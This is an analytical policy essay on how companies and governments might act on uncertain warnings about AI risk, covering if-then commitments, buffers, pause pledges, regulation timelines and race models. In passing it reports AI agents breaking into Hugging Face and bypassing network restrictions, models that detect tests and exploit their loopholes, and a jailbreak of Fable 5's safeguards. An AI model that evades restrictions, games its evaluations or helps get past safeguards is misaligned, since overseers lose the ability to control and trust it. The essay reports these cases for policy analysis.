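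Nevo proposes developing the tools so that companies or the government could deploy them quickly if AI systems became important enough, but does not ask companies to adopt every measure now. A government-led effort over two to three years would cover hardware, software, staff and buildings, as well as regular mock attacks by the government's own hackers. It would begin with a feasibility study and small prototype sites that run models but don't train them. In an emergency, a prototype could house a model that turned out, after training, to need much better protection. Full-scale sites would come last and cost tens of billions of dollars.

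The plan is only a partial hedge, because a prototype would not protect a model during training and a full-scale site would still take time to build after the decision to go ahead. Nevo doesn't price the early steps separately, so we can't say whether they are cheap enough to justify without a warning. Nevo does explain that companies won't take these steps unprompted because they would bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and spending heavily on security would put them behind competitors that don't.

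According to Karnofsky's 2026 post, Anthropic's leaders see a reasonable probability that within two years models will reach capabilities that call for protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to achieve that protection in two years without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's work so much that the effect would be similar.

Karnofsky was defending Anthropic's decision to drop a commitment to such protection, so he had a reason to call it infeasible. Nevo wants the protection built and also thinks it is years away, which makes the estimate more credible. But Karnofsky relies partly on the RAND report that Nevo helped write, so their estimates are not independent.

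### Preparing early and acting late

Karnofsky's Carnegie essay describes how people can prepare for a danger without agreeing on when it will arrive. In an if-then commitment, a company or regulator specifies a dangerous capability, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, and the protections required for a model that has it. If a model has that capability, the developer must delay release or further development until the protections are in place.

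His main example is a model whose advice could give someone without relevant expertise a substantial chance, perhaps over 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal them.

Someone who expects such a model next year can accept this because they expect the protections soon, and someone who expects it in 30 years can accept it because they expect to pay for little more than the tests.

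Most of the benefit of an if-then commitment comes from work done before a test shows that the capability has arrived. A company that expects the capability in three years can work back from that date to decide when to hire security staff. METR's policy director reports in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) that these commitments lead companies to hire more people for safety and security than they otherwise would. METR helped invent the commitments, so he is not a neutral judge. He also describes a firm with 30 employees that might have to stop all its research and move everyone to security to meet the requirements.

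*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) reserves commitments for protections that are costly or need long preparation, such as strong security for model weights. A company can adopt a quick, cheap measure without one as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible, as it could with the cheapest hedges in the worked example.

Commitments also worked badly at Anthropic for the hardest protections. Karnofsky credits the company's policy with better defences against people who try to trick its models into helping with biological weapons. Those defences needed many departments to cooperate, and a public goal gave them a reason to. But protection against states seemed so far out of reach that preparing for it never became as urgent.

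Karnofsky also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not reached the relevant thresholds, because the policy would have required a pause or slowdown if they had. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. But a trigger with a very expensive consequence gives a company a reason to miss the signal, which could lower the hit rate of its late tests.

### Working out a buffer in months

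If a protection takes months to build, a company has to start building it before a model reaches the tripwire. It therefore needs a lower warning threshold, and the gap between the warning threshold and the tripwire is called a buffer. Karnofsky's Carnegie essay recommends acting when tests suggest that the tripwire is fairly near. OpenAI's early Preparedness Framework similarly called for stronger security if the company forecast that a model would reach the High risk level.

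Suppose a capability doubles every d months and the protection takes R months. The company then has to start when

warning threshold = danger threshold / 2^(R/d).

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. Suppose, as an invented example, that models become dangerous when they can complete 20-hour tasks, and that a protection takes six months to develop. Task length would grow by a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4, in those six months, so a company would have to start work when models can complete tasks of about 8.3 hours.

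| Time the protection takes | Start at this task length if it doubles every 8 months | Start at this task length if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 18.3 hours | 17.3 hours |
| 6 months | 11.9 hours | 8.3 hours |
| 2 years | 2.5 hours | 35 minutes |

A company that had relied on AISI's earlier estimate of an 8-month doubling time would have started the six-month protection when models reached 11.9 hours. At the faster pace, models would have reached 20 hours about 3.5 months later, 2.5 months before the protection was ready.

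The buffer also has to cover the time between tests, because a model may pass the warning threshold just after a test. With six months between tests, the six-month protection needs a 12-month buffer, and the warning threshold falls from 8.3 hours to 3.4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company decided in October 2024 to allow up to six months of improvements between full assessments, instead of three, because frequent testing was crowding out better testing. The change may well have been sensible, but it requires a larger buffer.

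The same 2024 revision dropped a fixed sixfold buffer. Anthropic said the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be, and it switched to informal estimates of how further research would change a model's performance. A fixed number can be wrong, as the two doubling times show, but outsiders will find it harder to notice when an informal estimate is wrong.

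Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes adjusting buffers to the pace of progress, much as bank regulators can raise capital requirements during a credit boom. The pace, measured regularly over weeks to a few quarters, would set the basic level of control, and a dangerous test result could tighten it immediately. Frequent updates might have caught the change from 8 months to 4.7 months sooner. Nobody has tried the system, and some of the weights in its formulas are placeholders.

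The calculation is no longer useful for a protection that takes two years. A trigger set at 35-minute tasks would produce many false alarms, because completing one is very weak evidence of when, or whether, models will complete 20-hour tasks. Models have also already passed that trigger, since Mythos Preview solved all of AISI's tasks of eight hours or longer every time. Under these assumptions, anyone who wants protection against states by the time models reach the danger threshold should already have started.

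### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

A pledge to pause is supposed to create the lead time a company needs, because the company stops whenever its protections are not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that pledge.

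The company's main argument was that the risk depends on all developers. If one of them paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both of which concern models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams:

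- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also expects a long period in which a company can neither show that the risk is low nor convince others that it is high. He thinks a company that paused alone during that period would mostly look as if it were crying wolf, and its rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity. He still thinks a lone pause could be right in some future situation, but he doesn't want Anthropic to commit to one in advance.

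Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy organisation GovAI, disagree with part of this in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They argue that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risk seriously and might have pushed others to act, whereas a published report that admits to unacceptable risk while defending a release would not have the same effect. They also expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

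Williams and Freund became more positive as they studied the new policy. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy let it use weaker protections if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. They would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would break. They also welcome Anthropic's regular risk reports, which cover some models it uses only internally, though Anthropic still judges most of its own progress.

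It is hard to know whether a pause would have alarmed others or merely helped competitors, because no leading company had tried a long one. The new policy's effect on slow safeguards is clearer. It now includes protection against theft by states only as a recommendation for the whole industry, although this measure most needs an early start. In April, Anthropic reported that it had launched the ambitious security research projects promised in the plan that accompanies the policy. Those projects begin to build the kind of option Nevo wants, but the company describes the plan's goals as public targets, not firm commitments, so it has no obligation to finish them.

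### The pauses of summer 2026

Within months, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training anyway. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* that after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic had similar incidents and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause after another agent got around its network restrictions (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*).

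The summer's pauses can support either side of the argument about the pledge. Defenders of the rewrite can say that Anthropic paused when it had good reason to, even though its policy no longer contained a general promise to do so. Critics can reply that each company decided for itself what to stop and when to resume, and acted only after its models had broken into other people's systems. Incidents like these provide very precise evidence, but too late to warn the first victims.

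Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe a policy like Anthropic's would lead any leading company to pause or slow down significantly on its own. The August pauses do little to contradict him, because they were short, covered only part of the companies' training, and were responses to incidents, not to capability thresholds. The September pause may be harder to reconcile with his view if it lasts.

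Painter suggested in 2025 that incident reports might have to replace some test results as triggers, because models were becoming too capable for the tests. The summer's events fit that suggestion. Triggers based on incident reports would be more precise but would come even later, so a company that relied on them would need more of its protections ready in advance.

The pauses also show which safeguards a company can put in place during a pause. A two-week pause may be long enough to fix a faulty test environment or add monitoring, but a company that waited for protection against states would have to stop for two years or more while its rivals continued.

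If an AI company pauses, somebody else still has to use the time to produce masks and screen DNA orders. Mengesha criticises company policies for concentrating on prevention and neglecting how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if it failed. He proposes a public registry in which all of them would file if-then plans for the same set of scenarios. Each plan would state the trigger, the action and the money set aside for it, and the authority in charge would look for gaps between the plans. If every plan for a biological attack relied on a stockpile that nobody had bought, the authority could discover this while there was still time to buy one.

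## Should governments regulate AI on ambiguous evidence?

A company can restrict access to its own model, but only a government can require every DNA supplier to screen orders or every AI developer to report a dangerous test result. Governments have more reason than companies to start early because they act more slowly, but they also have more reason to be sure first because their rules are harder to undo.

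### The evidence dilemma

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, describes the choice between acting on limited evidence and waiting for stronger evidence as an "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. Waiting could leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to reduce the risk if AI capabilities suddenly leap ahead.

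In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) restate the dilemma and add that governments acting early might entrench ineffective measures or adopt harmful ones. An entrenched measure raises F, the penalty for a false alarm, because its burdens continue after the alarm has proved false.

Waiting doesn't always improve the evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. The evidence is robust for harms from AI-generated media and for software vulnerabilities, but for risks from future capabilities it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Governments can regulate the first two on ordinary evidence, so the dilemma is mostly about future capabilities.

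David Collingridge described an older version of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can easily change its course but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are obvious, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can correct cheaply when they prove wrong.

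Collingridge worried mainly about entrenched technology, and Bengio and colleagues worry about entrenched rules as well. Irreversibility can therefore count for or against early action, as it does with quasi-option value. Collingridge's advice still helps because it favours rules that expire or that regulators can adjust, and releases that a company can withdraw.

One response is to delay precautions against some risks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind argue that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to be counterproductive. They prepare for some risks now and wait for more evidence about the relevant capabilities before preparing for others. Waiting is reasonable only if that evidence will arrive in time. They expect that it will, because AI progress does not usually involve large jumps as long as developers increase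 their inputs steadily, though they accept that the overall pace may speed up. Someone who expects large jumps, which the report treats as possible, should defer less.

### How long a law takes

| Rule | Proposed | Became law | Takes effect | Time from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU powers to enforce rules on general-purpose models | April 2021 | 2024 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| EU duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | April 2021 | 2024 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
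| EU duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | April 2021 | 2024 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
| Illinois audits of AI developers | By June 2025 | July 2026 | 2028 | At least 2 years 6 months |
| California transparency law | Early 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | About a year |

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators added them during the negotiations. Those rules applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the report of the same name, gives the same enforcement date. Even counting from ChatGPT's release, the rules took three years and eight months to become enforceable.

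The Act's duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to apply on the same day, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products a year later. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. It moved that deadline to December 2027 and the second to August 2028. The Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards companies needed were late. Opponents of early rules can argue that legislators passed duties nobody was ready to apply. Supporters can reply that the EU changed the timetable before the duties applied, so the law was less entrenched than critics feared.

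Even a narrower rule can take years. Illinois legislators were already considering audits of advanced AI developers in June 2025, and the audits required by the state's law, SB 315, begin in 2028. If the audits had to begin before models could complete 20-hour hacking tasks, an invented danger threshold, the buffer formula in the previous section gives the latest point at which legislators could start. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, they would have to start when models could complete tasks of about 14 minutes. Few legislators would vote for a costly rule on that evidence.

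A legislature therefore can't use an ordinary law as a late response. It can instead hedge by passing general powers early and letting a regulator use them when better evidence arrives. Those powers still have to be specific enough that the regulator knows what it may do and companies can guess when it will act.

### What economic models recommend

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how quickly a society should adopt a technology that is more productive than the old one and improves faster, but may cause a disaster. After a disaster, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back to the old one. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe.

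The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology gradually, typically starting slowly and speeding up. Sectors that haven't adopted it don't risk being unable to abandon it later, and society learns while they wait. If a disaster would cause large damage that grows with the technology's productivity, faster technological progress is a reason to adopt more slowly, because it would make the disaster worse. Without regulation, companies adopt too quickly when other people bear part of the damage.

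A regulator would find this hard to apply. Carpenter and colleagues note that the best policy in the model depends on "damage thresholds", and they ask how anyone would estimate the damage before it happened.

Joshua Gans reaches a different conclusion in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025). He assumes that regulators learn about harms by seeing people use the technology. Faster adoption then reveals harms sooner and lets regulators react, so he generally favours it, especially if society can reverse the adoption.

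The main assumption that separates the two models is whether evidence comes with time or with use. A simplified calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much it matters. Let p be the initial probability that the technology is dangerous, and let λ be the yearly rate at which a dangerous technology would reveal itself in full use. After t years without a disaster, the probability that it is dangerous is

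p × e^(−λat) / (p × e^(−λat) + 1 − p).

In this formula e is the mathematical constant, not effectiveness. The value of a is 1 if evidence comes with time, and the fraction of full use that society allows if evidence comes with use. With p = 10% and λ = 0.2, five quiet years lower the probability to 3.9% if evidence comes with time, but only to 9.1% if it comes with use and society allows a tenth of full use. A regulator who restricted the technology would then have learned very little, and might wrongly find the quiet years reassuring.

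In the worked example, the case for acting on the early alarm also depends on whether the late signal arrives regardless of the response. Suppose the decision maker can recover half the cost of a response by cancelling it when the late signal finds nothing. If the late signal arrives either way, responding now is better unless a late response averts more than about 66% of the loss. If only use of the system can produce the late signal, responding now prevents anyone from learning that it is safe to cancel the response, and the threshold falls to about 46%.

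Gans's assumption fits frequent, limited harms, such as bad medical advice or a chatbot that encourages fraud. Regulators can count such cases and correct the product. The assumption fits much less well if the first clear evidence would be a catastrophe, because finding the harm sooner would mean suffering it sooner. Hacking falls between the two. A few dozen organisations with private access to Claude Mythos Preview learned much about what it could do, without the risk of a general release.

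A regulator may not know how developers learn, and developers may know more than they disclose. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the policy with the best guaranteed result whatever developers learn. They assume that research is irreversible, since knowledge such as how to build a bomb can't be unlearned, and that the regulator would stop earlier than developers would on the same evidence, perhaps because it is more averse to risk or because outsiders bear some of the harm. Their policy leaves development untaxed up to a fixed limit and then stops it. If the regulator is also learning, it can move the limit. The policy resembles a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can experiment freely within a boundary.

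### Rules that produce evidence

A government that hears a vague warning can also require better evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill on AI safety, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice the same month. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, endorsed no particular bill but set out principles for new ones. They favour three kinds of measure:

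- Developers publish information about their safety practices and their tests before release.
- The law protects whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models. Many of those tests break a company's terms of service, so a researcher can lose access or face a lawsuit for finding a flaw.
- Somebody collects reports of harm after release, as medical regulators do for drugs.

California adopted some of these ideas in SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law went from proposal to taking effect in about a year, far faster than the EU's rules, but it also requires much less of companies.

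Bommasani and colleagues also define evidence broadly. In medicine, evidence can be limited to randomised trials, but the science of testing AI is immature, so they count simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as harms that have already happened. They argue that early choices matter because they are hard to change later, citing the internet's early design as an example.

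In the worked example, halving the early signal's false-alarm rate raises the value of having both signals from 2.30 to 3.88. A rule that achieved this would be worth up to about 1.6 for each decision it informed, or about an eighth of the cost of a full response. If reporting rules covered both warnings and incidents, regulators could also begin to estimate the missing error rates for warnings about AI, at least for harms that are common enough to count.

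Rules that produce evidence do not stop any harm by themselves, and they are worth nothing if nobody would act on the results. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study, and that industries have demanded more evidence to delay regulation. Tobacco companies did this in the 1960s, and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s.

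Officials can cause this delay by holding an early alarm to the same standard of evidence as a late one. That standard sounds reasonable, but in the worked example it would lead an official to ignore a warning worth acting on.

But tobacco and fossil fuels were real dangers, so they can't show how often demanding evidence prevented a mistake. A fair test would also include alarms that proved false. The tobacco case is perhaps a better argument for disclosure than for a lower standard of proof, because the companies knew more about the danger than they told the public. AI developers could also know more than the public, since they run most of the tests of their own models.

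Casper and his colleagues reach a practical conclusion similar to that of Bommasani and colleagues. Casper's group thinks the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify, study and debate the risks, and lists 15 goals that would do so. But it is more worried than Bommasani's group about what happens while the evidence accumulates, especially if companies can prolong that period.

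### Resilience and restraint

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to reduce uncertainty, and they support monitoring and incident reporting, but they are much more sceptical of restrictions on who may develop or release powerful models. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that such restrictions are hard to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one failure could affect everybody. They would rather strengthen the systems an attacker would target, so that society can absorb harm and recover.

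They also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly even when the technology changes quickly. If that is right, governments have more time to gather evidence than the pace of new models suggests. The argument is convincing for harms that depend on ordinary companies adopting AI, such as job losses. It is weaker for hacking, because a criminal doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator before using a new tool.

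Resilience measures such as stockpiles and screening also take time to build, probably years, so a government that prefers them to restrictions needs to act on an earlier and vaguer warning than one willing to restrict models at the last minute. A government can therefore hold off on restrictions while starting early on defences, but if it does neither, it is relying on the late warning alone.

The remaining disagreement is about costly restrictions on models that have not yet caused harm. In the worked example, a 21% chance of the threat can justify such a restriction, but only if it works early and well and can be lifted later. The case for early reporting rules, testing capacity and defences is much stronger, because they cost less and are useful against more than one danger.

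### Three months in Washington

The United States had no federal law on advanced AI models when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The next three months tested how a government responds to a late warning when it has prepared little.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected organisations |
| Late May | The White House postpones a draft executive order on AI |
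| 2 June | President Trump signs a nearly identical order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models |
| 26 June | Commerce clears Mythos 5 for some partners, and OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) creates a voluntary process in which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking ability. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the test and the process. The order rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a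 model.

Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed the earlier draft after inviting AI executives to the signing. In *A Buffer Is Not a Cure*, Rob T. Lee of the security training organisation SANS says that draft asked for 90 days instead of 30. He says security specialists wanted longer than 90 days and developers wanted far less. He compares the 30 days to a hurricane warning, which gives people time to prepare but doesn't stop the storm.

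Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 matters only for measures that take between one and three months. Patching at a small hospital probably takes longer than either window, and Lee doubts that such a hospital would get early access. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but offers them access to covered models only "where appropriate".

Ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger tool, an export-control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the company received it at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. Fable 5, the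 version with stronger safeguards, had been public for three days.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government was alarmed because researchers at Amazon had found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration.

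If every model can produce the same demonstration, the demonstration is almost no evidence about whether Fable 5 gives attackers something new (its likelihood ratio is about 1). It did show that somebody could get past part of the safeguards, which mattered because the safeguards were the main difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor.

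The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). Four days later he withdrew the remaining controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by the company's own measurement, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. A reader could conclude that the alarm was false, or that it was true and the government's pressure got the problem fixed. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick on the risks "now presented" by the models, a phrase that fits either reading.

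OpenAI had a milder experience. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that the company would at first offer its new models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. According to The Next Web (2026), no American company had previously launched a leading model under a government-managed access list. OpenAI had judged Sol to be below its Critical threshold for hacking, and it warned that such a process should not become the long-term default.

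### Did a lack of preparation make the response cruder?

Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that governments without expertise or agreed procedures tend to have only two options, a crackdown or acceptance. They describe the June events as a worldwide ban on Mythos, but the directive covered only foreign nationals. The wider shutdown followed because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign nationals apart from other users. This supports Leicht and Phillips-Robins's point, because export controls sort people by nationality, while the danger depended on what a user could make the model do.

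When one of Fable 5's filters blocks a request, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The government may therefore have had the narrower option of asking Anthropic to pass all security-related requests to Opus 4.8 until it had fixed the filter. People could have kept using Fable 5 for other work. To choose this option quickly, officials would have needed to understand the system and have the authority to make the request.

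The timing also suggests that the government was unprepared. The executive order's first deadlines fell on 2 July, and the government imposed and withdrew the controls before then. Its test for dangerous hacking ability was not due until August. There was no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak, a technique for getting past safeguards, has to be before a government acts. Anthropic and its partners started to draft one only afterwards. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

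- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

Based on Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first. A government might reasonably want someone other than the developers to set the scale.

Other facts fit the explanation less well. Anthropic had worked with the government and other testers for weeks before the launch, and together they spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, so the government did not lack access. A longer window under the order might not have found the Amazon technique either. Politics may also have played a part. Leicht and Phillips-Robins mention reports of frequent personality clashes between Anthropic and the government, which technical preparation would not remove. The government also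 chose to make the order voluntary, and did not do so just because of haste.

One episode can't settle the question, and nobody can observe what a better-prepared government would have done. The government's level of preparation probably explains how it responded better than why it responded. Officials worried about the jailbreak might have acted anyway, but with better tools they would not have needed to interrupt a service that Anthropic says had reached hundreds of millions of people. They reversed the decision within 18 days, much faster than the EU could amend its law.

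In the worked example, responding to a late alarm averts a loss of 16.8 on average and costs 12. If a lack of preparation raised the cost to 17, responding would no longer be worthwhile, even though the alarm is right 84% of the time. A government that prepares a narrower tool in advance can therefore act on late evidence that it would otherwise do better to ignore.

Anthropic says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Some officials wanted to go further, including Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, who called for developers to prove that models are safe before release, as drug companies do. Reversing the burden of proof in this way would delay many harmless models, because nobody yet knows how to prove that an advanced model is safe.

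Leicht and Phillips-Robins prefer to start with voluntary reviews by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has more AI expertise than most agencies. They think Congress is unlikely to pass a major AI bill in 2026, and they want the government to hire experts and build tests in the meantime. They doubt that either the government or outside testers could yet review every leading model before release.

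A crude late response can also make the next warning less reliable. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that a company with no duty to report dangerous biological abilities it finds in its own model may hesitate to tell officials who might shut it down. If companies hid a quarter of the real dangers they found, the late signal's hit rate in the worked example would fall from 95% to about 71%. That is below the 77% needed for hedging on an early alarm to be better than a full early response.

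## Can rival companies and states agree to act on an ambiguous warning?

An agreement between rivals needs a longer lead time than almost any other measure. A government that regulates alone has to convince its own legislators, which took the EU more than five years. Rival governments also have to convince one another, work out how to check each other's compliance, and get the result ratified at home. They can't complete the agreement until the government that is hardest to convince accepts it.

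Suppose two governments accept all the invented numbers in the worked example except the prior, which one puts at 10% and the other at 5%. After the early alarm, they put the chance of the threat at 21% and 11%. The threshold for a full response is 13%, so only the first government wants to act. After the late alarm, their estimates rise to 84% and 71%, and both exceed the threshold, which is now 60%. But by then a response would avert only a fifth of the loss, and a treaty that takes years to negotiate would probably avert none of it.

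Both governments would accept a hedge that costs 4, because it is worthwhile at any prior of at least 2.9%. Rivals may therefore be able to agree to prepare even when the evidence is too weak for them to agree to act.

### Why a rival doubts the warning

A company or state that wants to slow a competitor has a reason to exaggerate a danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, studies two competing AI labs, each with its own private warning system. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

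In the model, labs set their thresholds for action too high because they fear losing their place in the race, so even a compelling warning does not lead them to act together. A lab can also destroy its rival's trust in all the evidence they share by disclosing evidence selectively to make a warning look more severe. A warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify it independently.

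The worked example shows how selective disclosure weakens a warning. Suppose a lab runs four early indicators with independent errors, each with a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3, and tells its rival only that an alarm has sounded. At least one indicator will sound 99% of the time if the threat is real and 76% of the time if it isn't. A rival who knows this should raise its estimate from 10% to only 12.7%, just short of the threshold for acting. If the lab had shown all four results and three were alarms, the rival's estimate would have risen to 38%.

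The possibility of a faked alarm undermines late warnings more than early ones. A rival should ignore a late alarm if it thinks there is more than about a 5% chance that the lab would fake one when its test found nothing. For an early alarm, the threshold is about 43%. The late threshold is lower because a late response needs much stronger evidence to be worthwhile, so a little distrust is enough to rule it out. But a rival with access to the model can often repeat a late test, whereas nobody can rerun a forecast.

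The result about thresholds is theoretical, and nobody has measured how much competition raises real companies' thresholds. The result does fit Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic to conclude that models had not crossed the line.

### When two companies can hold each other back

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government's help. Each company chooses how fast to develop its technology, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race), and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. If the more capable company gets ahead of safety, a disaster may strike at any moment and end both companies' profits. Until then, a company with capability A and a rival with capability B earns

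exp(αA − βB),

where α is greater than β, so both companies gain if they advance together.

Pacing means that both companies advance only as fast as safety does. Let λ be the effective hazard, which summarises how quickly disaster tends to strike if both race. An outcome is stable if neither company could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain pacing.
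- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.

The lower limit is how much faster profits grow when both companies race than when both pace. The upper limit is how much faster one company's profits grow if it races instead of pacing while its rival's behaviour stays the same. Faster safety research lowers both limits, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

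When the hazard is between the two limits, both companies would do better if both slowed down, but neither gains by slowing down alone. In one example the limits are 0.5 and 1 and the hazard is 0.9. If its rival keeps racing, a company with a small lead earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit by slowing down, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. An agreement could help even if no court could enforce it, because each company would keep to it as long as it expected the other to.

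Fudenberg and Koh assume that both companies know how dangerous racing is. We can change a version of their example with a constant hazard so that a company is unsure. Pacing forever is worth 0.4 to the company, and racing forever is worth 0.5 if there turns out to be no danger, so pacing gives up a fifth of that value. Even if the danger were an immediate disaster that destroyed all of the company's value, the company should pace only if it thinks the chance that racing is dangerous is above 20%. This is the cost-loss rule with C/L equal to a fifth.

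An early alarm that raises the probability of danger to 21% is barely enough to sustain pacing, and only if racing would bring disaster almost at once. At the late alarm's 84%, a hazard of about 0.62 is enough, compared with 0.5 if the danger is certain. The numbers are only illustrative, but pacing is hard to sustain for a general reason, which is that a company in this model loses only its own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also counted some of society's losses.

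Secrecy makes pacing harder. Companies use new AI systems internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice for some time that a company has sped up. In a second version of the model, each company sees the other's progress only after a delay, which gives a company that speeds up time to build a lead. Pacing survives any delay if the hazard is high enough, but otherwise it survives only a short one. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest tolerable delay is about 0.61 units of time, and at a hazard of 0.6 it is about 0.09. Companies that think the danger is moderate therefore need to see each other's internal progress much sooner than companies that think it is high.

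Transparency can also backfire. In a model of military technology races by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically to win.

### Why a warning shot might not slow a race

A warning shot is a limited disaster that shows people a larger one is possible. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a warning shot probably would not make rivals cooperate, although many people expect it would.

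Two rivals are racing to deploy a technology worth V. Deploying it costs I. It is safe with probability π, and if it isn't, each side loses D. The follower gets a share S of the prize. The expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The leader and the follower face the same expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, so it does not affect a rival's choice between leading and following. Deploying first is better for the rival whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

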